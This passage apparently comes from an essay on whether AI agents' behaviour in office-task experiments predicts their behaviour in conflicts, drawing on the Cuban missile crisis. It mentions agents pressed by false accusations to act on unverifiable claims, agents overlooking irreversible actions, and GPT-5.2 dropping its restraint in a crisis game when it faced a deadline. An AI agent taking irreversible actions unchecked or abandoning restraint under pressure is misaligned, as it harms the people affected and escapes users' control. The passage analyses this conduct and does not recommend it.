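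Asking for information is also safer in office tasks than in a conflict, because the user usually wants the agent to succeed and has no reason to lie. When Robert Kennedy asked the Soviet ambassador about the ships on 23 October 1962, he got a wrong answer. An agent in a conflict would need sources that its opponent did not control, such as President Kennedy's reconnaissance planes.

The false accusations come closest to a threat in these experiments, because somebody presses the agent to act on a claim it cannot check. But the accuser does not punish the agent for refusing, and the agent has nothing of its own at stake. Pressure from a rival who could do real damage might make agents either more cautious or less cautious.

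AI agents' failures in everyday tasks probably carry over to conflicts better than their successes do. An agent that overlooks an irreversible action while booking a flight has no obvious reason to notice one during a conflict, when it has less time and more people are trying to mislead it. An agent that asks before acting in routine office work may not do so under pressure. GPT-5.2, for example, was restrained in Payne's crisis game until it faced a deadline.
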